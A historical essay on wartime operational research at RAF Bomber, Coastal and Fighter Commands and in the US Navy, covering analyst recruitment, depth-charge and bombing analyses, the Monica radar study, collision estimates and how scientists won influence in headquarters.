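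Very young people could do original work under good supervision. Dyson arrived at Bomber Command after two years of university, at the same time as John Carthy, who had been a leading actor in Cambridge student theatre, and Mike O'Loughlin, whom the army had discharged because he had epilepsy. Reuben Smeed, who ran the group studying bomber losses, knew which questions mattered to the Command, so Dyson did not need to know in advance. Smeed chose the problems and Dyson devised statistical methods for them.

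Dyson remembered about 30 researchers and an equal number of servicewomen from the Women's Auxiliary Air Force. The women interpreted photographs, did calculations, and worked as technicians, drivers and secretaries, and in his opinion they "did most of the real work". The official figures apparently leave them out, since the 36 members the Air Ministry counted at the end of 1942 were all in civilian grades (Dickins, Roberts, 13 scientific officers, 10 junior scientific officers and 11 assistants). If Dyson's proportions are about right, the section needed roughly twice as many people as the Air Ministry counted.

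Women also worked as scientists. Miss Goggin and Miss Lang-Brown were among Bomber Command's first researchers, and Fighter Command employed a few women graduates. The American section may have separated support staff from researchers less strictly. A caption in the Briscoe Center's *Photographs of the Air Force Operations Analysis Section* (1944) lists Sergeant Eileen Z. Hazelton alongside the male analysts as a member of the group studying bombing accuracy.

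The British sections' most common shortage was of people who had flown on operations. The sections often complained that the RAF made too little effort to send them aircrew who had completed their tours and had suitable degrees. The Air Ministry names one exception, Squadron Leader S. C. Davies, who had done aerodynamic research before the war and won the Distinguished Flying Cross as a bomber pilot in the Middle East. He then joined Fighter Command's section and ended the war doing operational research in New Guinea.

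Civilians could make up part of the difference. Several took navigation courses, one trained as a radar operator in a night fighter, and a few occasionally flew on operations. Few of the US Navy group's scientists had been on a ship when they joined, according to HistoryNet, but the group went further. One sailed with an escort carrier hunting U-boats, another went on a submarine patrol against Japanese shipping, and a third spent several weeks with the fleet off Okinawa at the height of the suicide attacks. ORG reported that such trips made the group's advice more immediately useful. This seems likely, because someone who has watched a crew at work can tell when a recommendation is too demanding for them.

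Fairlie did not defend the habits of his own branch, though other former servicemen might have. After the Normandy landings he reported that the self-propelled artillery in the Canadian sector had followed its doctrine and done no serious damage to the German defences.

### How long people should stay

The Air Ministry found good reasons to keep scientists in one place, although several heads of sections warned after the war that they went stale if they stayed too long. RAF officers rarely spent more than a year on a Command's operations staff, so the scientists were often the only people who remembered what the headquarters had already tried. Dickins advised Harris throughout Harris's time as commander-in-chief, and J. H. Orton, E. C. Baughan and J. R. Vezey kept working on the U-boat problem at Coastal Command. According to the Air Ministry, several scientists who spent the whole war in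 one section got better as new problems arose.

Moving people also helped because scientists who came home from overseas could tell the research establishments about conditions that designers in England might never have seen. The US Navy's group regularly moved its members between the bases and Washington. It spent more than half of its effort in the field during the first year and more than a third over the whole war. Because the central office kept the records and some of the staff, the group could move an analyst without losing everything that person had learned.

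A small section overseas could not do this so easily. It had to cover air defence, bombing and the war at sea with a handful of people, so each tended to specialise, and losing one could leave nobody who understood a branch of the section's work. Distances were long and communications poor, and a scientist often had to decide alone what to recommend. The Air Ministry concluded that these posts needed experienced people and had no room for "passengers".

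### How routine work weakened Fighter Command's section

Fighter Command's section took on routine work because it was useful. Early in the war, one of its observers noticed that the radar tracks of low-flying German aircraft faded out near the Thames estuary, possibly where they were laying mines. He or she told the naval liaison officer, and the Admiralty acted at once. The tracks were not a reliable guide to the mines, but the navy soon wanted the information regularly, and junior civilians had to supply it until the RAF took over. Later, one group collected records of enemy aircraft from radar stations and ground observers, while another compiled statistics on air operations and calculated likely losses in future ones.

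Each task was reasonable on its own, and refusing it would have disappointed officers whose help the section needed. But the work required more staff, and most of the new recruits had less research experience. By 1943 only five of the 63 scientific officers held senior grades. The Air Ministry blamed the statistical work for diluting the scientific staff and costing the section its best research qualities.

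That was probably only part of the cause. Fighter Command was also sending its most experienced researchers to lead new sections and replacing many of them with schoolmasters, so the section would have lost much of its original talent even without the statistics. A headquarters that wants its section to train leaders for other sections needs to allow for this loss when it judges the work of those who remain.

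Bomber Command needed at least as many figures, but a small subsection produced them with Hollerith machines, which sorted and counted records punched into cards. This left the main groups free to study why raids succeeded and why bombers were lost. The US Navy's group used similar machines from 1942 to record sightings, attacks and sinkings, and had a separate Intelligence Section to file and distribute reports. Much of this work was dull, but the group found that the work needed intelligent people as much as any other work did. A careless clerk could misfile a report or enter an attack wrongly, and an analyst might not discover the mistake for months, if ever.

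### Choosing people

This evidence is too weak to justify recruiting by discipline. It does justify insisting on some numerical training, since even the more unusual recruits generally worked with people who had it. It also justifies including someone who knows the equipment or the operation well. Otherwise, a recruiter would do better to look at how candidates handle a real problem. Dowding could judge E. C. Williams's team this way during the 1939 exercises, before he asked for a permanent section.

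A government recruiting AI specialists could do something similar by giving candidates the incomplete records of a past incident and a few days to advise on it. Their published work would be a poorer guide, because it seldom shows how they work with bad data and a short deadline. The exercise should include an official who knows how the decision would be made, since a candidate who asks the official nothing may be just as slow to consult the staff at a real headquarters.

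## How records of operations became advice

In his 1941 note, Blackett described the usual course of an investigation. The scientists took the records of an operation, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats, and worked out what it had achieved. They tried to explain the result from the known performance of the weapons and the conditions in which crews had used them. Then they considered what change in tactics might improve it. Blackett thought the first step was enormously valuable in itself, because staffs often did not know what their own forces were achieving.

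The analysts often chose the subject too. McCue, reviewing Budiansky's *Blackett's War*, observes that they found the best questions themselves. McCue adds that the British usually started from the figures and looked for a theory later, if at all, while the Americans started from a theory and used the figures to fill in the details. When a report recommended action, Larnder wanted it to estimate the likely benefit and briefly describe the method, so that readers could judge how far to trust it.

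### Depth charges set too deep

Coastal Command began the war with an anti-submarine bomb that was almost useless. Körner (2014), in *Aircraft versus submarine*, recounts that one of the Command's aircraft hit a British submarine, HMS Snapper, squarely at the base of the conning tower, and the only damage was four broken light bulbs. The depth charge was a much better weapon, but at first crews had little more success with it. E. J. Williams analysed the attacks made up to August 1941 and found that about 1 per cent had definitely sunk a U-boat, another 2.5 per cent had probably done so, and a further 15 per cent had caused some damage.

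Crews were using fuses set for 100 to 150 feet. McCue explains that about 50 seconds passed on average between a U-boat's disappearance and the aircraft's arrival overhead, and the setting matched the depth the boat could reach in that time. But the boat could also turn and travel some distance out of sight in those 50 seconds, so even at the right depth, the charge was seldom in the right place. If the boat was still on the surface, the crew knew exactly where it was, but the charge went off far below it. In Lancaster University's summary, the section argued that these settings were not really effective against U-boats at any depth.

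The charge's small lethal radius made the problem worse. A 250-pound charge would almost certainly sink a U-boat within 15 to 20 feet, but was less likely to sink one farther away. A charge that exploded at 100 feet was therefore lethal only to boats at least about 80 feet down. One that exploded at 25 feet was lethal to within 5 or 10 feet of the surface, and could break the hull of a surfaced boat.

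Williams then counted how often each situation arose. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than a quarter of a minute. He estimated that such a boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for longer. If so, these attacks offered nearly nine-tenths of the total chance of a kill, although the Command had chosen its fuses to suit the others.

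Williams recommended a shallow setting and a tighter pattern of charges, and the Command settled on 25 feet. An RAF paper of December 1939 had already made the same point about boats on or near the surface, and the Command's own staff knew that these were the best targets, but nobody had changed the fuses. Williams showed how much the existing setting weakened attacks, which a general statement that surfaced boats mattered most could not show.

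Even so, the Command could not act on the advice at once. According to the Air Ministry, no pistol (the device that fires the charge) could work at less than 100 feet in 1941, and one that worked at 25 feet did not appear until July 1942. The section also wanted a more powerful explosive. The chance of catching a U-boat in the blast was proportional to the cube of the lethal radius, so increasing the radius by 20 per cent would raise that chance by nearly three-quarters. But the Admiralty, which allocated explosives for the war at sea, gave priority to torpedoes and other weapons. Depth charges filled with Torpex, a stronger explosive, did not arrive until April 1942.

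### Where the charges fell

At the end of 1942 the results were still disappointing. The Command's staff wanted a bigger bomb, while the section wanted a larger number of small ones. Photographs showed that the crews' aim was the more urgent problem.

The crews believed their errors were about 20 yards along the line of flight and 10 yards across it, and the staff thought this reasonable. The section measured the errors from photographs taken during attacks. An analyst projected each photograph so that the horizon was level, giving a plan of the scene, then worked out the scale from something of known size, such as part of the U-boat. The errors were 50 to 60 yards along the line of flight and about half that across it, while the lethal radius was less than seven yards.

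In the summer of 1943 crews photographed about two-thirds of their attacks, but only about a quarter of all attacks produced a picture that the section could measure. In many other cases the photographs showed no U-boat or no horizon, or the crew started taking them too late. The measurements therefore came disproportionately from attacks on boats that were easy to see. These boats were also the most valuable targets, so the bias probably did little harm.

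When the analysts plotted the middle of every stick (the line of charges dropped in one attack) on a single diagram, the points clustered about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. Crews had orders to aim ahead, because the U-boat would move while the charges fell, but they were aiming too far ahead. Walton, who has studied the section's anti-U-boat work, reports that kills rose by 50 per cent after the Command withdrew the order. Later measurements showed that crews still tended to overshoot, especially in Liberators and Catalinas, whose pilots lost sight of the U-boat before release.

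The measurements also led the section to recommend spacing the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36. Close spacing works best when crews aim accurately, but when their aim is poor, wider spacing makes it more likely that one charge will land near the target. The section calculated that the change would raise kills from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks, and the Command agreed to it in March 1943. Williams had favoured a tight pattern in 1941, before anyone had measured how badly crews aimed in combat.

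### Why more attacks succeeded

The share of attacks on visible U-boats that ended in a kill rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944, and the section's advice was only one cause. Walton puts the rate as high as 60 per cent in the last months of the war, when crews saw few boats on the surface. The dates below come from the Air Ministry's history.

| Change | Date | Likely effect |
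|---|---|---|
| White paint on the underside and sides of aircraft | By the end of 1941 | U-boats saw the aircraft later |
| Torpex filling | April 1942 | Larger lethal radius |
| Pistol that fired at 25 feet | July 1942 | Explosion close to a surfaced boat |
| Wider spacing of charges | March 1943 | Better chance that one fell close |
| Radar on a wavelength of about 10 centimetres | Spring 1943 | U-boats could not detect its signals at first |
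| Mark III low-level bombsight | Mid-1943 | Better aim in some attacks |

Withdrawing the order to aim ahead also belongs on the list. Walton adds that U-boat crews may have become less well trained. The paint and the radar probably did more to help aircraft catch U-boats on the surface than to increase the chance of sinking each one, so they matter more to total sinkings than to kills per attack. The bombsight may have mattered less than its place in the table suggests, since crews sank more U-boats when aiming by eye.

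Writers credit different things for the improvement in air attacks on U-boats. Baxter calls the Torpex depth charge a war-winning weapon. In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Seek and Sink* (1992), the historian John Terraine says that the study of depth-charge attacks turned Coastal Command into a true U-boat-fighting force in July 1942. But the 25-foot pistol arrived that same month, and Torpex had arrived three months earlier, so the timing doesn't show which of them made the difference. HistoryNet says that in the American campaign, air attacks "instantly" became five times as lethal when the scientists changed the depth setting from 75 feet to 25. The change was slower at Coastal Command, where almost a year passed between the end of Williams's data and the arrival of the pistol.

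The kill rate rose sixteenfold, from 2.5 to 40 per cent, and a rough calculation suggests how much of that was due to the section. The wider spacing should have multiplied kills by about 1.4, if the forecast was right, and ending the order to aim ahead should have multiplied them by 1.5. Together these changes roughly double the rate. The remaining factor of eight must come from the shallow fuses, Torpex, the bombsight, more practised crews and everything else. The section had argued for some of these too, but other people had to invent, manufacture or allocate them. It is therefore easier to believe the same HistoryNet article's more modest statement that the analysts' proposals doubled or tripled the lethality of the anti-submarine campaign.

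The section also made mistakes. It put a good deal of work into an early low-level bombsight that failed, and in 1941 it was pessimistic about the Mark III, which became the only successful low-level bombsight. Its main strength was that it kept measuring results and could correct its advice.

### Telling a better weapon from a lucky one

By 1943 the section had records of enough attacks to detect fairly small differences. A headquarters often had records of only a few, as in Blackett's puzzle, where weapon A, supposedly the better one, had two successes and weapon B had four.

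With equal use, each of the six successes independently has a 0.6 probability of being A's if the technical department's calculation is right, and 0.5 if the weapons are equally good. A would have two or fewer successes 18 per cent of the time if the department is right and 34 per cent of the time if the weapons are equally good, so the result would not be surprising in either case.

The chance of exactly two successes for A is 14 per cent if the calculation is right and 23 per cent if the weapons are equal. The evidence therefore favours equality by only about 1.7 to 1. An officer who had been 80 per cent sure that the calculation was right, and thought equality was the only alternative, should still be about 70 per cent sure that the calculation is right.

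A larger number of successes in the same ratio would be much more informative. If A had scored six successes and B twelve, the chance of A doing so badly would be 2 per cent if the calculation was right and 12 per cent if the weapons were equal. The commander would then have good reason to doubt the technical department. Even if its tests were sound, crews in combat might be unable to use A as the testers had.

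This comparison assumes that crews used the two weapons equally often. If they had carried B twice as often as A, two successes for A and four for B would be what equally good weapons produce on average. Analysts therefore needed to know how many times each weapon had failed, but crews were less likely to remember failures than successes.

Blackett suggested that controllers and scientists could sometimes arrange operations to settle a doubtful point. Bomber Command did this with Kilfrost, a paste that helped to keep ice off aircraft. Half the force spread it on the leading edges of the wings and control surfaces, while the other half left the wings untreated. Losses were the same in both halves, so the Command chose the smaller application, which saved time and weight. The comparison could have missed a modest benefit from treating the wings, but without evidence of one there was little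 reason to carry the extra paste.

The section usually had to rely on comparisons that nobody had planned. No. 5 Group of Bomber Command encouraged its gunners to shoot first at night fighters, believing that this frightened the fighters off. German fighters changed their tactics during the same period, so comparing the group's record before and after the new policy would have mixed the two effects. The analysts instead compared the group's record with that of No. 1 Group, over the four months before the policy and the four months after it. They concluded that gunners who fired too readily attracted more attacks, and that bombers were increasingly damaging one another. This comparison would still mislead if the two groups had flown to different targets.

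### Monica and the problem of unequal risks

Dyson faced a harder version of this problem with Monica, a radar in the tail of a bomber that squealed over the intercom when another aircraft came up behind. He had to find out whether it saved lives. He could not simply compare the loss rates of bombers with and without it, because the RAF had fitted it unevenly. Halifaxes, which usually had higher losses, were more likely to carry it than Lancasters. The Command also tended to send Lancasters on more dangerous operations than Halifaxes.

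Dyson therefore divided the records by raid and by type of aircraft, so that one group might be the Halifaxes that attacked Bremen on one night. For each group, he worked out how many of the lost aircraft would be expected to have carried Monica if the device had no effect on losses. If a group has N aircraft, n of them with Monica, and L are lost, the expected number is L × n/N. The actual number varies around this by chance, and the usual formula for its variance is L × (n/N) × (1 − n/N) × (N − L)/(N − 1). Dyson subtracted the expected losses of aircraft with Monica from the observed losses in each group, then added up the differences and the variances over all the groups.

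The figures below are invented to show how the method works. They describe a single raid.

| Type | Aircraft | With Monica | Lost | Lost with Monica | Expected | Excess | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax | 100 | 60 | 8 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1.78 |
| Lancaster | 200 | 20 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Total | 300 | 80 | 14 | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 2.31 |

The RAF lost 6 of the 80 bombers that carried Monica (7.5 per cent) and 8 of the other 220 (3.6 per cent). Most of this gap arises because three-quarters of the aircraft with Monica were Halifaxes, which were lost more often than Lancasters. Comparing Halifaxes with Halifaxes and Lancasters with Lancasters reduces the excess loss to 0.6 of an aircraft. The standard deviation is 1.5, so an excess of this size could easily be chance.

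The example also shows why Dyson needed many raids. Analysts usually take a result seriously only if it is at least about two standard deviations from zero, which here means about three aircraft. Monica would have had to prevent more than half of the expected losses to reach that threshold. With more raids, an analyst can detect a smaller percentage reduction in losses, because the standard deviation grows more slowly than the expected losses.

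In the real data, the total excess was slightly above zero and smaller than its standard deviation. Dyson concluded that Monica was worthless and that the crews had been right to switch it off. His figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Crews usually switched Monica off because it raised so many false alarms and interrupted their conversation. He was therefore mostly comparing bombers with Monica installed to bombers without it. This was the right comparison for deciding whether to keep installing it, but it could not show what would have happened if crews had left it on.

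Counting losses had the advantage of including any harm the device did. The Air Ministry describes a similar worry about airborne radar jammers, whose signals the Germans might use to find the bomber. An analyst who counted only the attacks a device prevented would have missed such harm. Epidemiologists later developed much the same technique for combining clinical trials, and Dyson used it again to study whether experience helped crews survive.

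### How often bombers collided

Bomber Command wanted its aircraft to fly close together in a stream, because German controllers could direct a fighter more easily to a bomber flying alone. The crews were more afraid of collisions. They often saw other bombers come dangerously close, but hardly ever saw a fighter.

The section had first estimated the risk of collision in May 1942, when Harris was planning to send a thousand bombers to Cologne and needed an answer immediately. The RAF had no record of any loss or damage from a collision on earlier raids, which set a rough upper limit on how often collisions happened. The analysts then allowed for the greater density of aircraft, since twice as many bombers passing over a target in the same time make about four times as many pairs that might collide. They predicted no more than one collision an hour, and a later study found that the raid had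 lost only one aircraft to a collision. The records could have missed some earlier collisions, because two bombers that destroyed each other over Germany would have failed to return, but the forecast was good enough for the decision.

Dyson took up the problem in 1943 and tried theory first. In his formula, a bomber's rate of collision was the density of the stream, times the average speed at which two bombers approached each other, times the area within which they would touch. Crews' reports suggested that bombers moved up and down at about 40 miles an hour as they weaved, but this could be wrong by a factor of two, and the density could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the formula was useless for prediction. But Dyson could put in the highest plausible values and say that collisions destroyed no more than 1 per cent of the bombers on each operation, when total losses were about 5 per cent.

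Dyson needed reliable reports of collisions to improve his estimate. Crews reported many collisions over Germany, but they had usually seen an explosion and two burning objects, which could have been one bomber breaking in half. He trusted only the collisions over England and those over Germany from which the bombers had come home. There were eight of these. He removed one after questioning a pilot, who confessed that he and a friend had bumped into each other during a mock dogfight over Munich.

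That left seven collisions over Germany that the aircraft had survived. Over England, three collisions had been fatal for every one that the aircraft survived. If the same ratio held over Germany, 21 fatal collisions had destroyed 42 bombers in about 60,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), or 0.07 per cent. Dyson knew that the ratio might differ, because a damaged bomber had further to fly from Germany but its crew had a stronger reason not to bail out. He ignored both effects because they worked in opposite directions, though he could not know whether they were equal.

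Dyson felt confident that the estimate was right to within a factor of two. But chance alone could produce a count of seven if the true average was anywhere between about 3 and 14. So even if the ratio from England was exactly right, the loss rate could have been anything from 0.03 to 0.14 per cent.

The Air Ministry's history gives a different account of the evidence. It says that collisions over Britain were no help because they were few and happened in completely different conditions. The section's reports put collision losses at no more than 0.2 per cent of sorties, and a study of the ten months to January 1945 put them at no more than 0.25 per cent. These are upper limits, so they do not contradict Dyson's figure. Later evidence also made his ratio look fairly reasonable. By the winter of 1944 the section had more collisions to study, and it found that 64 per cent of the aircraft that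 collided over enemy territory were lost, compared with the 75 per cent Dyson had assumed. With the lower figure, his estimate would fall to about 0.04 per cent.

The choice between these numbers hardly affected the advice. Doubling the density of the stream would roughly double each bomber's risk of collision. This would raise losses per sortie by 0.07 percentage points on Dyson's estimate, and by 0.25 points even on the highest official figure. The Command would gain as long as the denser stream reduced losses to fighters by more than that. The section had already found that losses fell as concentration rose, and Harris ordered the bombers to close up.

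### Evidence from aircraft that did not return

Much of Bomber Command's information came from crews who got home, and the section most wanted to know what had happened to the others. Smeed interviewed some of the few men who were shot down and escaped, about 1 per cent of the total. Most had never seen a fighter. They remembered a sudden burst of fire, after which the aircraft fell apart.

The explanation was a system called Schräge Musik, in which a German fighter flew underneath a bomber and fired upwards. Dyson called not discovering it in time the section's greatest failure, and thought his own work on crew experience should have alerted him to it. The survivors' stories fitted this kind of attack, but they also fitted an ordinary attack from behind on a dark night. Better statistics might have led the section to suspect something, but someone would still have needed to think of guns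 that pointed upwards.

The analysts could not examine British bombers that had crashed in Germany, so in 1942 they looked at German aircraft shot down over Britain. About a quarter had fallen in flames, and the analysts assumed that British bombers caught fire about as often. They suspected that the main cause was fuel vapour exploding inside partly empty tanks. To test this, the Royal Aircraft Establishment fired one incendiary bullet into each of two such tanks, and both exploded immediately.

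The remedy was to fill the empty space in the tanks with nitrogen. Discussions and trials dragged on until April 1943, when the Command demanded the equipment for all its four-engined bombers. The first aircraft fitted with it flew a year later, but the equipment was soon withdrawn because of defects. The diagnosis was probably right, but by the end of the war it had saved few aircraft, if any.

### How much operational research changed the war

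The people best placed to assign credit sometimes declined to do so. Sternhell and Thorndike (1946), in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, drew on three years of analysis by the US Navy's group. They did not try to say who had done what, because the work came from British and American analysts, the armed services and other wartime agencies. This was sensible, since officers suggested ideas to scientists, scientists tested ideas that officers already had, and both depended on what factories could deliver. One of Coastal Command's groups, for instance, had asked to paint its aircraft a lighter colour before the section existed.

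Sir John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943, was more generous. According to Weapons and Warfare, he wrote in the foreword to Waddington's book that Blackett and other scientists deserved a great deal of the credit for defeating the U-boats that year. Slessor knew the campaign from the inside and had no obvious reason to flatter civilians, although forewords tend to be favorable. Walton reaches a similar view, calling the section's role in improving the Command's aircraft pivotal, but relies heavily on Waddington for evidence, so the agreement with Slessor is weaker support than it appears.

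Codebreaking makes the U-boat campaign especially hard to judge. Walton reports that Allied intelligence could identify which convoys were in danger with about 90 per cent reliability, so aircraft could concentrate on those. A search plan would then look more successful than it would have been without the intelligence. The Germans were also reading the Allied convoy cipher for part of the war. A formerly top-secret American study, *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, later examined how much such intelligence had affected the Atlantic campaign on both sides. During the war, most analysts could not have accounted for these effects even if they had known how.

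Success could also be brief. When bombers first dropped Window, strips of metallised paper that confused German radar, they lost only 12 of 791 aircraft over Hamburg, about a third of what Dyson's section expected. Within a month the German fighters had changed their methods and losses were back to about 5 per cent. Sternhell and Thorndike thought the one lasting lesson of the U-boat war was that each side kept answering the other's new weapons and tactics, so no other conclusion remained valid for long. A section might have done excellent work that improved results for three months but did not show in the figures for the year.

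Bernal argued that a lack of operational research had helped to defeat Germany, because the Germans failed to find counters to Allied weapons and spent too much on weapons that such research would have shown to be useless. There is some evidence for this. Walton notes that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, did not turn to scientists for help until the summer of 1943. The following winter his crews released balloons designed to produce false radar echoes, but these worked on a wavelength of 1.5 metres, while the latest Allied aircraft were using centimetre radar.

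Yet the Germans often adapted well without operational research sections. In August 1943 the U-boats went back to crossing the Bay of Biscay under water by day. According to the Air Ministry's figures, which include post-war corrections, 162 boats crossed between August and October and only three were lost. The German night fighters recovered from Window in weeks and used Schräge Musik for months before Dyson's section learned of it. Germany was also fighting several powerful countries at once and eventually ran short of fuel. Comparing a country that had operational research with one that did not cannot separate the effect of operational research from the effects of these other differences. The best evidence for the method comes from smaller comparisons, such as those of measured depth-charge positions, where analysts could at least identify what had changed.

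## How the analysts won a place in the headquarters

A sound finding changed nothing until someone with authority acted on it. To get their findings acted on, analysts needed desks close to the staff, permission to read secret records, a way of reaching the commander, and officers who believed their figures. A section could have some of these and lack the rest. At Coastal Command the scientists worked in the headquarters, read its records and advised the commander-in-chief, yet the staff chose a new anti-submarine bomb at a meeting where the section had no representative.

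### Why the scientists had to be in the building

Blackett argued that analysts should work inside a headquarters in a talk to senior Admiralty staff on 16 September 1941, when he was still at Coastal Command. According to the Royal Society's *Scientists at the Operational Level*, a catalogue entry for his notes, the talk and the paper based on it led to his appointment as the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research from 10 December. INFORMS's *Patrick M. S. Blackett* says the paper helped to define the field. The paper was partly advocacy, but its reasoning holds up.

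Blackett's first argument for putting scientists in the headquarters was secrecy. To study a campaign, they needed the signals, track charts, combat reports and weather records kept in operations rooms. Commands could not, in general, release this material to the technical establishments, so scientists had to analyse it in or near the operations room or not at all. Blackett had seen how much he could learn there. HistoryNet describes him visiting the navy's command centre in Liverpool one night in April 1941 and scribbling numbers in front of a wall chart of known U-boat positions.

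His other argument concerned new equipment. A Command that wanted a device sent its request to a ministry department, which passed it to a technical establishment. Blackett described the department as partly a filter room, partly a specialist office and partly a post office. Only the Command and its units knew what was happening on operations, but they might not know what a laboratory could build, so they could easily ask for something that crews did not need or that nobody could make. Blackett thought Britain had already wasted considerable effort in this way. He therefore wanted scientists at the headquarters who could explain each side to the other. He thought laboratories also needed direct contact with the squadrons, so he did not want these scientists to be the only channel.

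Coastal Command's section had to do this kind of explaining in a dispute about how high to fly. The Telecommunications Research Establishment had calculated that the range at which airborne radar could detect a submarine grew as the square root of the aircraft's height, so a crew flying four times as high should detect one twice as far away. Trials seemed to confirm this, and the staff adopted a policy of flying high. Some squadrons disagreed, because at 5,000 feet the echoes from the sea spread so far across the screen that they hid the submarines.

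The section checked the theory against operational records. Above 500 to 1,000 feet, the detection range grew much more slowly than the laboratory had predicted, while the sea echoes did spread roughly as the square root of the height. A crew should fly at the height where the detection range exceeds the reach of the sea echoes by the most, which may be well below the height where the detection range is greatest. With the early Mark II radar, there was little or no gain from flying above 2,000 feet. The squadrons had been largely right, but showing it required someone with access to everyone's records.

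Even so, the laboratory and the Command's signals branch kept arguing with the section until the autumn of 1942, when the Germans learned to detect the Mark II. The Command used operational results to choose the height for later radars. The sections generally got on well with the laboratory and went to its informal "Soviets" discussions, but they resisted becoming what the Air Ministry called a "sales agency" for the laboratory's devices.

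The army's scientists began further from the people they were supposed to help. Their research group belonged to the Ministry of Supply, which Copp thinks ensured it had very little direct connection with the army. Its leaders tried to make up for this by getting to know officers at the training schools.

Fighter Command unintentionally tested whether its analysts needed to work in the headquarters. In 1943 its section moved from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, a few miles away. The move separated the scientists from the operations and intelligence branches, and the Air Ministry says that their work soon fell below standard. The section later rejoined the headquarters. Nothing suggests that it had lost the right to see records or consult the commander, so distance alone may have caused the decline. An analyst who has to telephone to ask what an odd report means will probably ask less often.

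This was a poor test, though. By 1943 the section had lost many of its best people and taken on a lot of routine work, so its standard might have fallen even if it had stayed at Stanmore. The Air Ministry does not say how it judged the work, or whether it improved after the section came back. What happened at Garston supports Blackett's argument, but the argument about secret records is stronger because it does not depend on one short episode.

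### Getting better records

Bomber Command's section could see all the files on past operations, but this access was little use if nobody had written down what the analysts needed to know. Much of the information came from exhausted crews who had just landed. The main source was the Sortie Raid Report, a form that intelligence officers filled in as they questioned each crew. It recorded the target, the time, height and heading of the attack, what the bomb aimer had in his sight, and any damage to the aircraft.

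This form grew out of a discussion among the group commanders in August 1941 and closely followed one that No. 5 Group already used; the scientists did not impose it on the Command. No. 5 Group tried the new version for two months, and the other operational groups adopted it the following April. The headquarters dropped questions as soon as it no longer needed the answers, to spare the crews and the overworked intelligence officers. This probably also produced better data, since a tired man answering a long list of questions will start to guess.

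At Fighter Command, scientists earned goodwill by being useful in small ways. Once the groups had their own filter rooms, the section kept an observer at each group headquarters to deal with new radar stations and changes to old ones. Much of this work was unobtrusive, but the Air Ministry thought it mattered more than its immediate results suggested, because it got officers of all ranks used to having scientists in their discussions and let the section move into new subjects.

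One of these subjects was how ground crews spent their time. In July 1943 a small party joined a night-fighter squadron at Hunsdon and recorded every quarter of an hour what each maintenance man was doing. People often resent such studies, but the squadron soon accepted the recorders as part of the station. It might have been less welcoming if a distant ministry had sent them a few years earlier, before the RAF was used to scientists.

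### Reaching the commander

Bomber Command's section normally reported to the senior air staff officer, and to the deputy commander-in-chief once that post existed, but its head, Dickins, could go directly to the commander-in-chief at any time. Other section heads in Britain had the same privilege. It let them raise an urgent or awkward finding with the commander-in-chief without going through the branch it concerned.

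It also mattered who employed and controlled the scientists. In 1943 the director of scientific research at the Ministry of Aircraft Production argued that his ministry should appoint and control all the scientists working for the Air Ministry. He had a reasonable case, since his ministry had supplied the sections' staff and was responsible for developing the equipment they studied. The Air Staff replied that operational research also covered tactics and logistics, which his ministry was not qualified to judge. It wanted the sections to keep answering to their commanders.

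The Air Staff was probably right, though it was also protecting its own territory. A scientist whose employer had built a radar set might hesitate to report that the set worked badly, and a commander might suspect this even of an honest scientist. The two ministries put off the question of control until the end of the war. In the summer of 1945 they agreed that the Air Ministry's adviser would deal with how the RAF used its equipment, while the other ministry's scientists would advise on research, development and production.

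Direct access to the commander did not guarantee that the section would hear about a decision in time. In the early days at Coastal Command, the staff and the scientists were sometimes out of touch with each other. At a meeting where the section was not represented, the staff decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge. The Air Ministry judged this almost certainly a mistake. It thought a 100-pound bomb would have been a better substitute if the Command had needed one, but the depth charge remained the best weapon of its kind throughout the war.

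A scientist might have offered a rough calculation. The 600-pound bomb weighs 2.4 times as much as the depth charge. If a bomb's lethal radius grows as the cube root of its weight, a common approximation for explosions, the heavier bomb's radius is about a third larger. If the chance of a kill grows as the cube of the radius, as the section had reckoned, each heavy bomb is 2.4 times as effective. But an aircraft can carry only 1/2.4 as many of them, so the Command gains nothing from the heavier bomb.

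The heavy bomb does worse against a U-boat on the surface. The crew knows the boat's depth, so the main uncertainty is where the bombs will hit the water, and the chance of a kill depends more on the area each explosion covers. That area grows as the square of the radius, so a heavy bomb covers about 1.8 times as much as the lighter one, but the same total weight of heavy bombs covers about a quarter less. By this reasoning, even lighter bombs should do better, but a 100-pound bomb would have to explode closer to the hull, which may be one reason it was not an improvement in practice.

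The staff may have had other reasons for wanting the bomb, and a scientist at the meeting might have lost the argument. The staff and the section did disagree about the size of bombs at the end of 1942. But the staff would at least have had to consider the objection before committing people and factories to the new weapon. The Air Ministry concluded that it was most necessary for a section to attend staff meetings. Even a head of section who can see the commander at any time needs someone to tell him when there is something to discuss.

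### Larnder's rules for reports

In June 1943 Larnder wrote a memorandum on how Coastal Command's section should prepare and distribute its reports. He had led Fighter Command's section before this one, and his rules suggest that he had seen reports cause trouble. The section's "absolute and paramount duty" was to serve the Command. Its scientists gave much of their advice in conversation or in notes added to files rather than in reports.

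When the analysts did write a report, Larnder wanted them to consult officers during the investigation and while drafting it. A scientist had to believe that his training gave him something the average officer lacked, or the Command would have no reason to employ him. But he had to believe just as firmly that officers had experience he lacked. Before a report went to a senior commander, the branches concerned normally added their comments, so he could read the findings and the objections together.

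This procedure let staff officers correct misunderstandings before they reached the commander, and kept them from feeling ambushed by criticism of their branches. Larnder hoped that the consultation would leave the branches with little to add except their agreement. But a scientist could win that agreement by softening a report as well as by improving it. The attached comments would cover only the branches' objections to the final version, so the commander would not see what the author had already taken out.

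Larnder let drafts for use within the Command discuss almost anything, in forceful language, provided that they were honest and constructive. He compared the section to a court jester, who could say things to the king that would be an offence from anyone else. He thought the section should use this privilege sometimes and never abuse it. The comparison is apt. A jester could speak freely partly because he had no power and belonged to the court. Similarly, the section gave no orders, and its freedom applied only to drafts that stayed inside the Command.

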